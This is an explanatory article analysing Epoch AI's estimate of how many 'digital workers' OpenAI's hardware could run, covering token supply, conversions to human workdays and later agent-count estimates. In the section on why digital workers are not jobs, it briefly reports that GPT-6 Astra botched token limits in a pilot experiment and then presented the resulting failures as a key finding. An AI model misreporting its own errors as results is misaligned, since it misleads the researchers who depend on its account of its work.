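# Epoch AI's estimate of how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy

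## What Epoch AI asked and what it answered

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had enough hardware in autumn 2025 to run about 7 million "digital workers". A digital worker is the amount of AI output that equals what one person gets done in an eight-hour working day, counting only tasks that AI could already do. Their 90% interval is 400,000 to around 300 million, meaning that they see about a nine in ten chance that the true number lies in that range.

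Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla wrote the piece for Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, chips and data centers and studies where the trends lead. It came out on 3 October 2025 in Epoch's weekly newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, whose posts are shorter and more opinionated than the institute's formal papers. The posts give their writers' views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse, so "Epoch's estimate" is shorthand for the estimate of these three researchers. They called their calculation speculative and back-of-the-envelope, and they published the code for it.

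The interval matters as much as the median of 7 million, because it runs from 400,000 to 300 million digital workers, a 750-fold range. OpenAI could match the workforce of a large city at the low end, and its digital workers would outnumber all workers in the United States at the high end. Confusingly, Denain and colleagues put the number at "tens of millions" in the one-line summary that accompanies the piece. That is inside the interval, and one of their two ways of converting tokens into workers yields 80 million, but it is higher than the median they settle on in the text.

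### The growth argument behind the count

The authors wanted the number because of an argument about economic growth. In the Epoch AI post it takes only a few sentences, which come apart into four steps:

1. Labor limits growth. An economy can invest in more buildings and machines every year, but it cannot invest in more people in the same way, and equipment adds less and less when there is nobody new to use it.
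2. The number of AI chips can double in a year. The human population cannot.
3. If AI can fully substitute for human workers, then more chips mean more workers, and the workforce can grow many times faster than it does today.
4. Since labor was the limit, the economy could then grow many times faster too.

Everything after step 2 is conditional on AI being able to fully substitute for workers in 2025, and Epoch AI says plainly that it could not.

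Step 2 is the easiest to check. Epoch AI pointed to OpenAI's spending on computing power, which rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, and warned that this growth might slow. Later data from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) show no slowdown through the end of 2025. The computing power available to OpenAI roughly quadrupled each year, from about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million a year after that (one H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip).

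A single company can grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, so the world's total AI computing capacity matters more for an argument about the whole economy. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that this total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Human populations grow by about 3% a year at their fastest, and at that rate they take more than twenty years to double.

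Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) gave an earlier, longer and more exact version of the short argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They define explosive growth as a year in which the world's real output exceeds its highest level in any earlier year by more than 30%, which rules out a mere recovery from a disaster. They then ask what happens in a textbook growth model when labor becomes "accumulable", meaning that people can increase its stock by reinvesting what the economy produces.

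In their simplest version, output is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where L is the number of workers, human or digital, K is the stock of ordinary capital, and A stands for the level of technology, which they hold fixed. Doubling L alone raises output by about 62%. Doubling L and K together doubles it. In an economy with only human workers, saving can raise K but not L, so each further round of investment yields less than the last. Once saving can also buy digital workers, at a cost of c dollars each, both inputs can grow together and the returns stop shrinking.

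Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth passes 30% a year if the cost of a digital worker, c, is no more than about $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves. They put c at around $15,000 by taking an estimate of how much arithmetic the human brain does and pricing that much arithmetic on current chips. At that cost, a savings rate of 20% is enough, which is about what Western countries have historically saved. The result does not depend on better technology or cheaper chips, since the model holds both constant.

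It depends heavily on c, which was a guess in 2023 because no AI system could stand in for a worker and the brain was the only model on which to base an estimate. The 2025 post instead estimates the same quantity from the chips OpenAI had and how many people's worth of work GPT-5 could do on them. This is a better basis than the brain for tasks GPT-5 could do, but it provides no basis for tasks it could not do. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation leading to explosive growth this century at about even.

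### Three questions, of which the post answers one

According to Epoch AI, knowing how far away explosive growth is requires knowing how many digital workers AI companies can deploy today, how far AI is from fully substituting for human workers, and how both are changing over time.

The post estimates only the number of workers. It avoids the question of substitution by counting only tasks that AI can already perform, and it leaves the trends to later issues of the newsletter. This is a sensible way to divide a hard problem, but readers can infer little from the headline figure alone about how near explosive growth is, because a company could have the hardware for a billion digital workers that can only translate.

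Epoch's researchers have since returned to both of the questions they put off. On substitution, Ho tried in early 2026 to hand over some of his own tasks to AI, including rebuilding the web interface for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* counted a task as complete only if Ho would want to use the result. The AI failed every task, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

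Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run AI agents grew considerably faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6 times over the same year. If that pattern lasts, a forecast of the digital workforce based only on chips will be too low. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gives a newer count, but it counts continuously running model sessions, so its totals are not directly comparable with the 7 million.

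### The units and the formula

The calculation measures work in tokens. A token is the piece of text that a language model reads or writes in one step. It can be a word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Users do not see these reasoning tokens, but OpenAI counts them as output and charges for them. A two-line reply can therefore take thousands of tokens to produce.

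Inference means running a finished model to produce output, while training is the process that creates the model. The two compete for the same chips, and only those that OpenAI devotes to inference can run digital workers. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training.

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and a chip's computing power is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs each second. Producing a token takes a large and fairly predictable number of operations, so Epoch AI can estimate how many tokens a given stock of chips could produce each day.

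Because companies use many kinds of chip, Epoch AI converts them all into H100 equivalents. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, which makes it a familiar unit of comparison. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' specifications, and Epoch AI warns that actual performance can differ.

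With these units the whole method fits on one line:

**digital workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens per human workday**

For the numerator, Epoch AI estimates a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. For the denominator, it combines two very different figures, one based on the speed of human thought and the other on the number of tokens GPT-5 uses for programming tasks. An answer of 7 million digital workers implies roughly 2.7 million tokens per worker each workday, or about two million words, most of which nobody would read.

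If OpenAI doubles its token supply, the number of digital workers doubles. If a new model does the same tasks with half the tokens, the number doubles again. Neither change requires AI to gain new abilities. The number could even fall as AI improves, for instance if people switch to a more capable model that uses far more tokens per task. The interval Epoch AI reports is wide because the formula's numerator and denominator are both uncertain, and an error in either one carries over fully to the estimate.

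A digital worker here is a rate of output, not a particular chip or copy of GPT-5. The estimate divides everything the hardware produces in 24 hours by the equivalent of eight hours of a person's work, so running the hardware overnight raises the count. Epoch AI acknowledges that it glossed over how fast the AI systems run. One very fast session could do the work of several digital workers, and several slow sessions might add up to only one.

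OpenAI's inference chips were already busy in autumn 2025, largely with the billions of messages that ChatGPT handled every day. The company could have run all 7 million digital workers only by taking those chips away from its customers.

### Why this is not 7 million jobs

Epoch AI warns against picturing the 7 million "digital workers" as employees at their desks. A job consists of many tasks, and the estimate covers only those that AI can do.

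For example, a year later Epoch tested much stronger models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models a set of tasks that the institute's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. They had to remove one task, making a basic chart, because Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. On the remaining tasks, the two best models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but by the institute's standards every piece of their work would have needed revision or been thrown away.

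How useful the hardware looks depends on whether one counts hours of charts or vacancies filled. Suppose that basic charts take up one hour of an analyst's eight-hour day and that AI can do nothing else in the job. Hardware for 7 million digital workers could cover that hour for 56 million analysts. But it could not fill even one analyst's job, because each would still have seven hours of work that only a person can do.

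Buying more chips does not close this gap. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra carry out a pilot experiment, it set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A thousand more copies would presumably have been prone to the same mistake. Epoch AI wrote more generally that people could do many tasks that the AI systems of 2025 could not do with any amount of inference computing power.

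## How many tokens OpenAI could produce in a day

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token supply from the company's chips and again from ChatGPT's traffic, then combined the results into a median of about 19 trillion. Few of the inputs are published figures.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power, autumn 2025 | 1.1 million H100 equivalents (90% interval 800,000 to 1.4 million) | Estimated from press reports |
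| Share used for inference | 44% | Estimated |
| Peak speed of an H100 | about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s | Published specification |
| Utilization | 5% to 30% | Estimated, partly from two open models |
| GPT-5's active parameters | 50 to 300 billion | Guessed |
| ChatGPT messages a day | 4 billion | Extrapolated from reported counts |
| Tokens per message | 4,000 | Guessed |
| API tokens, relative to ChatGPT's | one quarter | Guessed |

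### From chips to tokens

The figure of 1.1 million H100 equivalents is close to what Epoch AI's later series implies. If OpenAI's total grew steadily between the year-end figures in that series, it would have been about 1.2 million in late September 2025.

If 44% of the 1.1 million went to inference, OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents for running models. At peak speed, over the 86,400 seconds in a day, they could perform

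480,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

No company gets close to that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilization is the share of the peak that they achieve in practice. Epoch AI put it at 5% to 30%, partly on the basis of its estimates for Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, two models that anyone can download and run. A utilization of 12% brings the total down to the 10^25 FLOP a day that Epoch AI uses. (The multiplication here uses 8-bit speeds throughout. Epoch AI assumed 4-bit arithmetic on the newer chips that support it, which is roughly twice as fast.)

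The next input is the cost of a token. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training, and many large models use only some of them for any one token. Each of these active parameters takes one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. OpenAI has not disclosed how large GPT-5 is. Epoch AI's range of 50 to 300 billion active parameters gives 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, and so

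10^25 ÷ 600 billion ≈ 17 trillion tokens a day

10^25 ÷ 100 billion = 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI rounds this to "around 10 to 100 trillion". This range is based on a fixed daily FLOP. If utilization varies as well, the range widens to between about 7 trillion and 250 trillion. Utilization and active parameters each span a factor of six, while the chip count spans less than a factor of two, so better information about OpenAI's data centers would hardly narrow the range. To narrow it, outsiders would need to know how many active parameters GPT-5 has and how efficiently OpenAI runs it.

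### From messages to tokens

The usage route starts from a reported count. ChatGPT handled 2.627 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier, which is growth of 5.8 times in a year. Epoch AI assumed that this pace continued for another three months:

2.627 billion × 5.8^(1/4) ≈ 4.1 billion messages a day by September.

At 4,000 tokens per message, 4 billion messages come to 16 trillion tokens. Epoch AI added a quarter of that for the API, the paid service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, and reached 20 trillion.

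An error in the extrapolation would have a fairly small effect on the total. If growth had stopped in June, the total would be 13 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. The assumption of 4,000 tokens per message matters more, and Epoch AI gives no source for it. Four thousand tokens is about 3,000 words, far longer than an ordinary chat reply. Hidden reasoning could explain some of the length, and so could counting input tokens as well as output.

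Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites data on request lengths from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The average request had about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. OpenRouter and ChatGPT mostly serve different customers, but if ChatGPT messages were the same length, the estimate from usage would be 4 trillion output tokens a day, or 34 trillion including input. Epoch AI's estimate of 20 trillion lies between the two and matches neither way of counting.

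### Input tokens and the check against Google

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by taking a mixture of their probability distributions. The median, 19 trillion tokens a day, is close to the usage-based estimate and near the bottom of the chip-based range of 17 to 100 trillion. As a check, Epoch AI compared it with Google's output, reportedly 980 trillion tokens processed in July 2025. Epoch AI converted that to around 35 trillion a day (dividing by July's 31 days gives just under 32 trillion) and concluded that its own figure was "probably in the right ballpark".

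Google's count probably includes input tokens, which weakens the comparison. Emberson and Sevilla judged that a later Google total of 1.2 billion tokens a second "very likely" includes both input and output. They assumed eight input tokens for each output token and estimated the output at about 130 million tokens a second. At the same ratio, Google's output in July 2025 would be about 3.5 trillion tokens a day. Many of Google's tokens also come from short search summaries, which do not need a model as large as GPT-5.

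It is also unclear whether OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day include input as well as output. Epoch AI refers both to tokens that AIs "process" and to tokens that GPT-5 "generates". The hardware-based estimate can't resolve this, because under the 2-FLOP rule reading a token takes as much compute as writing one. If the 19 trillion includes eight input tokens for every output token, GPT-5 was writing only about 2 trillion tokens a day. This affects the estimate of digital workers, because Epoch AI divides the token supply by the number of tokens GPT-5 uses on a task, and it prices those as output.

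### Capacity and use

Epoch AI's mixture combines a chip-based estimate of how many tokens OpenAI could have produced in a day with a message-based estimate of how many it did produce. Averaging the two is a little odd, because OpenAI can't have produced more tokens than its hardware allowed. The usage figure, if it is right, is therefore a lower bound on capacity, and treating it as a second estimate of capacity probably pulls the median down.

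The rough agreement between the routes also means that OpenAI had little idle hardware, so its digital workers would have had to displace ChatGPT's users. Some capacity may have been free at quiet hours, when agents could have worked without displacing anyone. OpenAI could also have taken chips from its researchers. Using the 56% of its computing power that Epoch AI leaves out of the count would have more than doubled the supply, but it would have stopped work on the next model.

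### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

The calculation so far uses a fixed number of operations per token. This is a fair approximation for short chats but not for the long sessions in which AI agents do most of their work.

When a request arrives, the model first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill. It can process all of the prompt's tokens in parallel, so the chips load the weights from memory once and do a lot of arithmetic with them. The chips' arithmetic speed therefore limits how fast prefill runs. Prefill saves intermediate results in the KV cache, so the model doesn't have to process the whole prompt again for each new token.

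The model writes its answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. For every new token, the chips have to load the weights and the cache again but do only a little arithmetic, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processors, usually limits the speed. Companies partly get around this by serving many users together, since loading the weights once can then produce a token for each user. But the chips still have to load a separate cache for each user, and it grows as the session gets longer.

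Emberson and Sevilla used Kimi K2.6 as their example, an open model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. At 4 bits each, the weights fill 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can load them in just under a millisecond. One user's cache takes up about 0.28 gigabytes after 8,000 tokens and would take up about 4.5 gigabytes after 128,000. Loading the caches of 100 users at that longer length would take nearly as long as loading the model, and the rack would have to load them all again for the next token.

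Long prompts need more arithmetic too. The model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the total work grows with the square of the prompt's length. The rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter leaves out these comparisons.

Epoch AI noted in 2025 that the memory problem would show up in the calculation as lower utilization. Treating it this way is a reasonable shortcut, but it makes utilization depend on the kind of work. A figure that suits chatbot traffic could be much too high for a coding agent with a hundred pages of code in its cache.

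### A capacity model that includes memory

Emberson and Sevilla modeled both stages directly. They estimated how many output tokens per second Kimi K2.6 could produce on all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million. In their model, each request produced a 1,000-token answer, and each user had to receive at least 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed that feels acceptable.

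For each stage, Epoch AI calculated the time for arithmetic and the time to move data, and used the longer one. It then accounted for two common techniques. In chunked prefill, the chips start on the next prompts when they would otherwise be waiting for memory. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single pass, which raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

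To see how far real chips fall short of this theory, Epoch AI fitted its theoretical model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share the newer AI model's design. The runs came from InferenceX, a public collection of benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The 65% applies only while arithmetic is the bottleneck, so it is consistent with an overall average utilization of 5% to 30%. For the shortest prompts, the correction reduced a GB200 rack's estimated output from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

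The middle column below shows the world totals. For comparison, 19 trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. That figure is for one company with a different model and a different mix of chips, so the last column makes a crude adjustment. The chips in the model made up about 40% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's 480,000 H100 equivalents for inference equal about 6% of that 40%.

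| Prompt length | World capacity, output tokens per second | Scaled to OpenAI's inference chips, output tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 100 trillion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 30 trillion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | about 3 trillion |

By this measure, 19 trillion tokens a day is on the low side for chat, plausible for coding requests of average length (about 25,000 input tokens), and about seven times too high for very long sessions. If all the digital workers needed prompts of 128,000 tokens, the estimate would drop from 7 million workers to about 1 million.

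The scaled figures probably overstate how many tokens OpenAI could produce. Many of its chips in autumn 2025 were older than those in the model, and Epoch AI's lowest guess for GPT-5's active parameters is well above Kimi's 32 billion. The calibration is also least certain for a full rack, the case that matters most. Before the correction, the theory overestimated output in the test runs by a factor of five on average. The gap was smaller in the runs with the highest output, but even the largest of those used much less hardware than a rack contains.

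One simplification has the opposite effect. The model treats every request as a single exchange with a fresh prompt, but an agent makes many requests that share most of their text, and the chips can keep the cache from one step to the next. Emberson and Sevilla themselves assumed that 80% of input tokens came from a cache when they estimated the cost of coding agents. SemiAnalysis has since added a benchmark based on coding-agent traffic, which should give a better calibration for this kind of work.

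The 40-fold fall from the first row to the last is also partly due to counting only output tokens. With input tokens included, the world total falls only about threefold, from 180 billion a second to 65 billion. The chips still process a lot of text in the long sessions, but very little of it is newly generated.

### How the supply has grown

OpenAI has far more hardware now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate is based on OpenAI's disclosure that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity, converted into computing power using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and assumptions about which ones OpenAI had. It leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which might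 add 25%, or 50% at most.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Some outside forecasts put the company at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Since newer chips do more with each watt, Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's computing power would rise another fourfold, to about 7 million H100 equivalents. If half of that went to inference, OpenAI would have about seven times the inference hardware it had in autumn 2025. Scaling up the 19 trillion in proportion gives about 140 trillion tokens a day, for a model that takes as much computing power to run as GPT-5.

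Even that may understate the growth for agents, because H100 equivalents measure only arithmetic capacity. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an Inference Performance Index that also includes memory and communication between chips. Li combined the index with sales data and found that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic capacity supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

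Emberson and Sevilla had expected a smaller difference. They found that arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4 times a year and memory bandwidth 4.1 times, and projected that the world's token capacity for a fixed model would grow at the slower rate, regardless of prompt length. Li's figure of 4.6 is higher than both rates, but it covers a single year in which much better chips arrived, and the two pieces define capacity differently.

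The chip supply may grow more slowly from here. The computing power added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If that rate holds, growth in the world's total computing power will slow toward it, from a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. OpenAI's computing power could grow faster than the total for a while if the company rented a larger share of the world's chips. Its share was only 10% to 15% at the end of 2025.

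## How many tokens equal a day of human work

Epoch AI converted 19 trillion tokens a day into digital workers by estimating, in two ways, how many tokens equal one person's working day. The first estimate uses the speed of human thought and gives about 240,000 tokens a day, or 80 million digital workers. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for programming tasks and gives 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day, or 24 million down to 2.4 million digital workers.

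### Thinking speed

It would be easy to count the words a worker speaks or writes, but people think a lot more than they say or type. Epoch AI therefore started from a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, an eight-hour day comes to

380 × 60 × 8 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 240,000 tokens

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million digital workers.

Other writers have used quite different speeds. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Speed of Human Thought Is Far Slower Than the Average Wi-Fi* describes a study that puts human thought at ten bits a second, the information rate of someone typing 120 words a minute. At that speed, the same calculation gives about 250 million digital workers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed. That implies a human speed of 600 words a minute, which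 gives about 50 million digital workers.

This fivefold disagreement probably matters less than the assumption that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI warned that this assumption might not be true, so it tried a second conversion.

### Programming tasks

The task conversion uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data between two formats, with only examples to show the rules,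 takes 56 minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

AI agents attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster.

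The 50% figure combines very uneven results across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Epoch AI took 100,000 to 1 million tokens as GPT-5's typical use on a task that takes a person an hour, and multiplied by eight:

19 trillion ÷ (8 × 100,000) ≈ 24 million digital workers

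19 trillion ÷ (8 × 1 million) ≈ 2.4 million digital workers.

Researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute, led by Evelina Fedorenko, found that the kinds of problems that take people longest also require the most processing from reasoning models. This is some evidence that tokens can be converted into human work time, but it doesn't support any particular number of tokens per hour.

Multiplying by eight is more doubtful. It treats a working day as eight separate one-hour tasks, but METR distinguishes many short tasks from one long task in which each step depends on earlier ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily more difficult beyond that. A day-long project is therefore likely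 to be a good deal harder for GPT-5 than the one-hour tasks, and may well take more than eight times the tokens.

In *Compute as People*, Milkweed converted METR's results into chip time instead of tokens. Milkweed estimated that $80 of AI use at API prices did about 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 per hour of human work. That was half the price of renting an H100 for an hour, so half an hour on an H100 would replace an hour of expert labor. Milkweed applied this ratio to about 4 million H100 equivalents worldwide and got 8 million workers.

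At the same rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100 equivalents for inference would do 960,000 hours of human work every hour, as much as about 2.9 million people working eight-hour days. This is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. It is only a partial check, because both calculations rely on METR's tasks, and because API prices include a profit margin, so the chip time inferred from them is too long.

### Combining the two conversions

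Epoch AI combined the conversions partly because it did not know how many human tokens equal one GPT-5 token, and because the answer depends heavily on the task. It gave the example of translation, which takes GPT-5 far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. If a translator gets through 3,000 words in a day, GPT-5 could write the same translation in about 4,000 tokens, a sixtieth of the 240,000 in the thinking-speed conversion. But debugging can easily take more than 240,000 tokens for a few hours' work.

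No single number of tokens will equal a day of human work for both kinds of work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) makes a similar point about ability: some simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly are hard for AI, while AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

The reasons for combining the conversions are good, but the result is hard to reproduce. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities this uncertain, the midpoint of the task range is about 7.5 million workers, and the midpoint between that and 80 million is about 25 million. The median of a mixture always lies between the medians of its parts, so given these central values, the combined estimate should fall between 7.5 million and 80 million. Epoch AI's answer of 7 million is slightly below that range, and the text of the piece does not give the weights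 used to combine the conversions.

Besides the "tens of millions" in the one-line summary by Denain and colleagues, two remarks in the piece fit a higher number:

- Epoch AI describes an estimate of 100,000 workers, based on the computing power of the brain, as about 500 times smaller than its own. Seven million is only 70 times as many, and 500 times as many would be 50 million.
- It also describes the world's working population as "two orders of magnitude larger", or about 100 times. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, which is 500 times 7 million. A hundredfold gap would imply about 35 million digital workers.

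The low end of the 750-fold interval, 400,000 workers, is also lower than the stated inputs allow. Even dividing 10 trillion tokens a day, the low end of the chip-based range, by 8 million tokens per workday gives about 1.25 million workers. The full calculation must therefore allow for more uncertainty than the text describes. Until someone reconciles these figures, it is safer to treat the median as somewhere from several million to several tens of millions than as 7 million.

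### Objections to the worker unit

Agents read the same text many times because each request repeats most of the session so far. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared with 1.4 trillion for humans, and that agents were mostly rereading text.

It makes an enormous difference whether these tokens count. Milkweed quotes figures for RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research tasks that METR also uses. The agents consumed about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in an average eight-hour run. If a run did a day's human work, 19 trillion tokens would support 38 million workers counting only output, but just 640,000 counting everything. (An agent's eight hours need not match a person's, so neither figure is a real estimate.)

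People usually reply that rereading tokens takes little compute. Benchmark pages such as SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* use recordings of real coding sessions, in which most of each request comes from the cache. Counting cached tokens as if they took as much compute as new ones would make the estimated workforce too small, but leaving them out would make it too large, because the cache still takes up memory that other sessions could use.

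Failed attempts also add to the number of tokens needed. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks on which models succeed 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those on which they succeed half the time. If that holds for GPT-5, the curve implies a success rate of about two thirds on one-hour tasks. A task would then take 1.5 attempts on average, and a count of 7 million based on single attempts would fall to under 5 million. Retrying doesn't help with tasks that GPT-5 always fails, but the definition of a digital worker already excludes those.

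Human checking could be a bigger problem. METR's tasks are scored automatically, but in most jobs a person has to check whether the work was done correctly. Seven million digital workers would finish 56 million one-hour tasks a day. If each task took a person ten minutes to check, the checking would occupy about 1.2 million full-time employees.

The choice of human baseline is also debatable. METR's professionals were skilled but new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer. In a small test on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held generally, 7 million digital workers would do the work of only 400,000 to 1.4 million experienced employees. The 7 million figure could still be fair for work that companies would otherwise give to newcomers.

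Software is a small part of the economy, and probably one that suits AI better than most. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, and notes that most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success. Epoch AI's count lacks an estimate of how many tokens it takes to do an hour of, say, legal work or bookkeeping. The thinking-speed conversion doesn't depend on programming, which is a reason to keep it in the mixture, but it doesn't measure how AI performs on any of this work.

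The human equivalent of a digital worker also depends on its speed. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million digital employees, close to Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI alone. It then adjusts for agents that produce code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as people, which makes the 6.8 million equal to 68 million to 680 million humans. Agents show no such gain on ordinary desktop software, where the best agent succeeded about as often as people (72.7% of the time against 72.4%), but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

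Forecasters who count copies of a model have to state a speed for the same reason. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 running in parallel, each producing ten words a second. AI 2027 forecast that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Those copies could count as a million workers or 50 million, depending on the question. Epoch AI avoids this choice by measuring total output, but that measure can't show whether a project with many dependent steps would finish sooner.

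A last complaint is that people who see only the headline will mistake the number of workers for a number of jobs. Reporting the number of tokens instead would avoid this confusion, but few readers could judge whether 19 trillion tokens is a lot.

### Counting brains

Some earlier estimates skip tokens entirely and divide the available computing power by that of a human brain. Epoch AI did this for comparison, assuming that a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s:

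10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 86,400) ≈ 100,000 workers.

This calculation assumes each brain works around the clock. Epoch AI's other conversions compare 24 hours of computing with eight hours of human work. On that basis, the count triples to about 350,000, which is one-twentieth of 7 million.

If both numbers were right, GPT-5 would do its tasks with a twentieth of the brain's computation. This is possible, since a pocket calculator is better than the brain at long division with far less computation, and GPT-5 doesn't have to run a body. But nobody knows the brain's FLOP/s with any precision, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the method doesn't distinguish between tasks such as translation and debugging.

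### Counting running agents

Epoch AI changed its unit in October 2026. Jason Li's report *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* counts concurrent agents, where each agent is one continuously running session of a model. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million such sessions of frontier models.

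Li and Bye summarize the method, which has two steps. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, limits how many chips can be made. Li first used projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 manufacturers could produce. Li then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each could run at once, using benchmarks and estimates of what an hour of agent time costs.

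The number of agents depends heavily on the model. In *The Epoch Brief* of October 8, 2026, Stewart gives 30 million to 60 million agents for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper model.

To compare agents with employees, Li and Bye assumed that agents work all 168 hours of the week while a full-time employee works 40:

33 million to 171 million × 168 ÷ 40 ≈ 140 million to 720 million full-time workers.

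The 1.9 billion cheaper agents would match the hours of 8 billion workers, about as many as there are people on Earth.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, runs a benchmark that shows what "agents per chip" means in practice. Its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes simulated agents that work through recorded coding sessions, with requests averaging about 27,000 input tokens and short pauses while software tools run. The testers add more agents and measure how fast each one receives its output. NVIDIA reports results for minimum speeds of 20 and 60 tokens a second per agent, and a lower minimum generally allows more agents.

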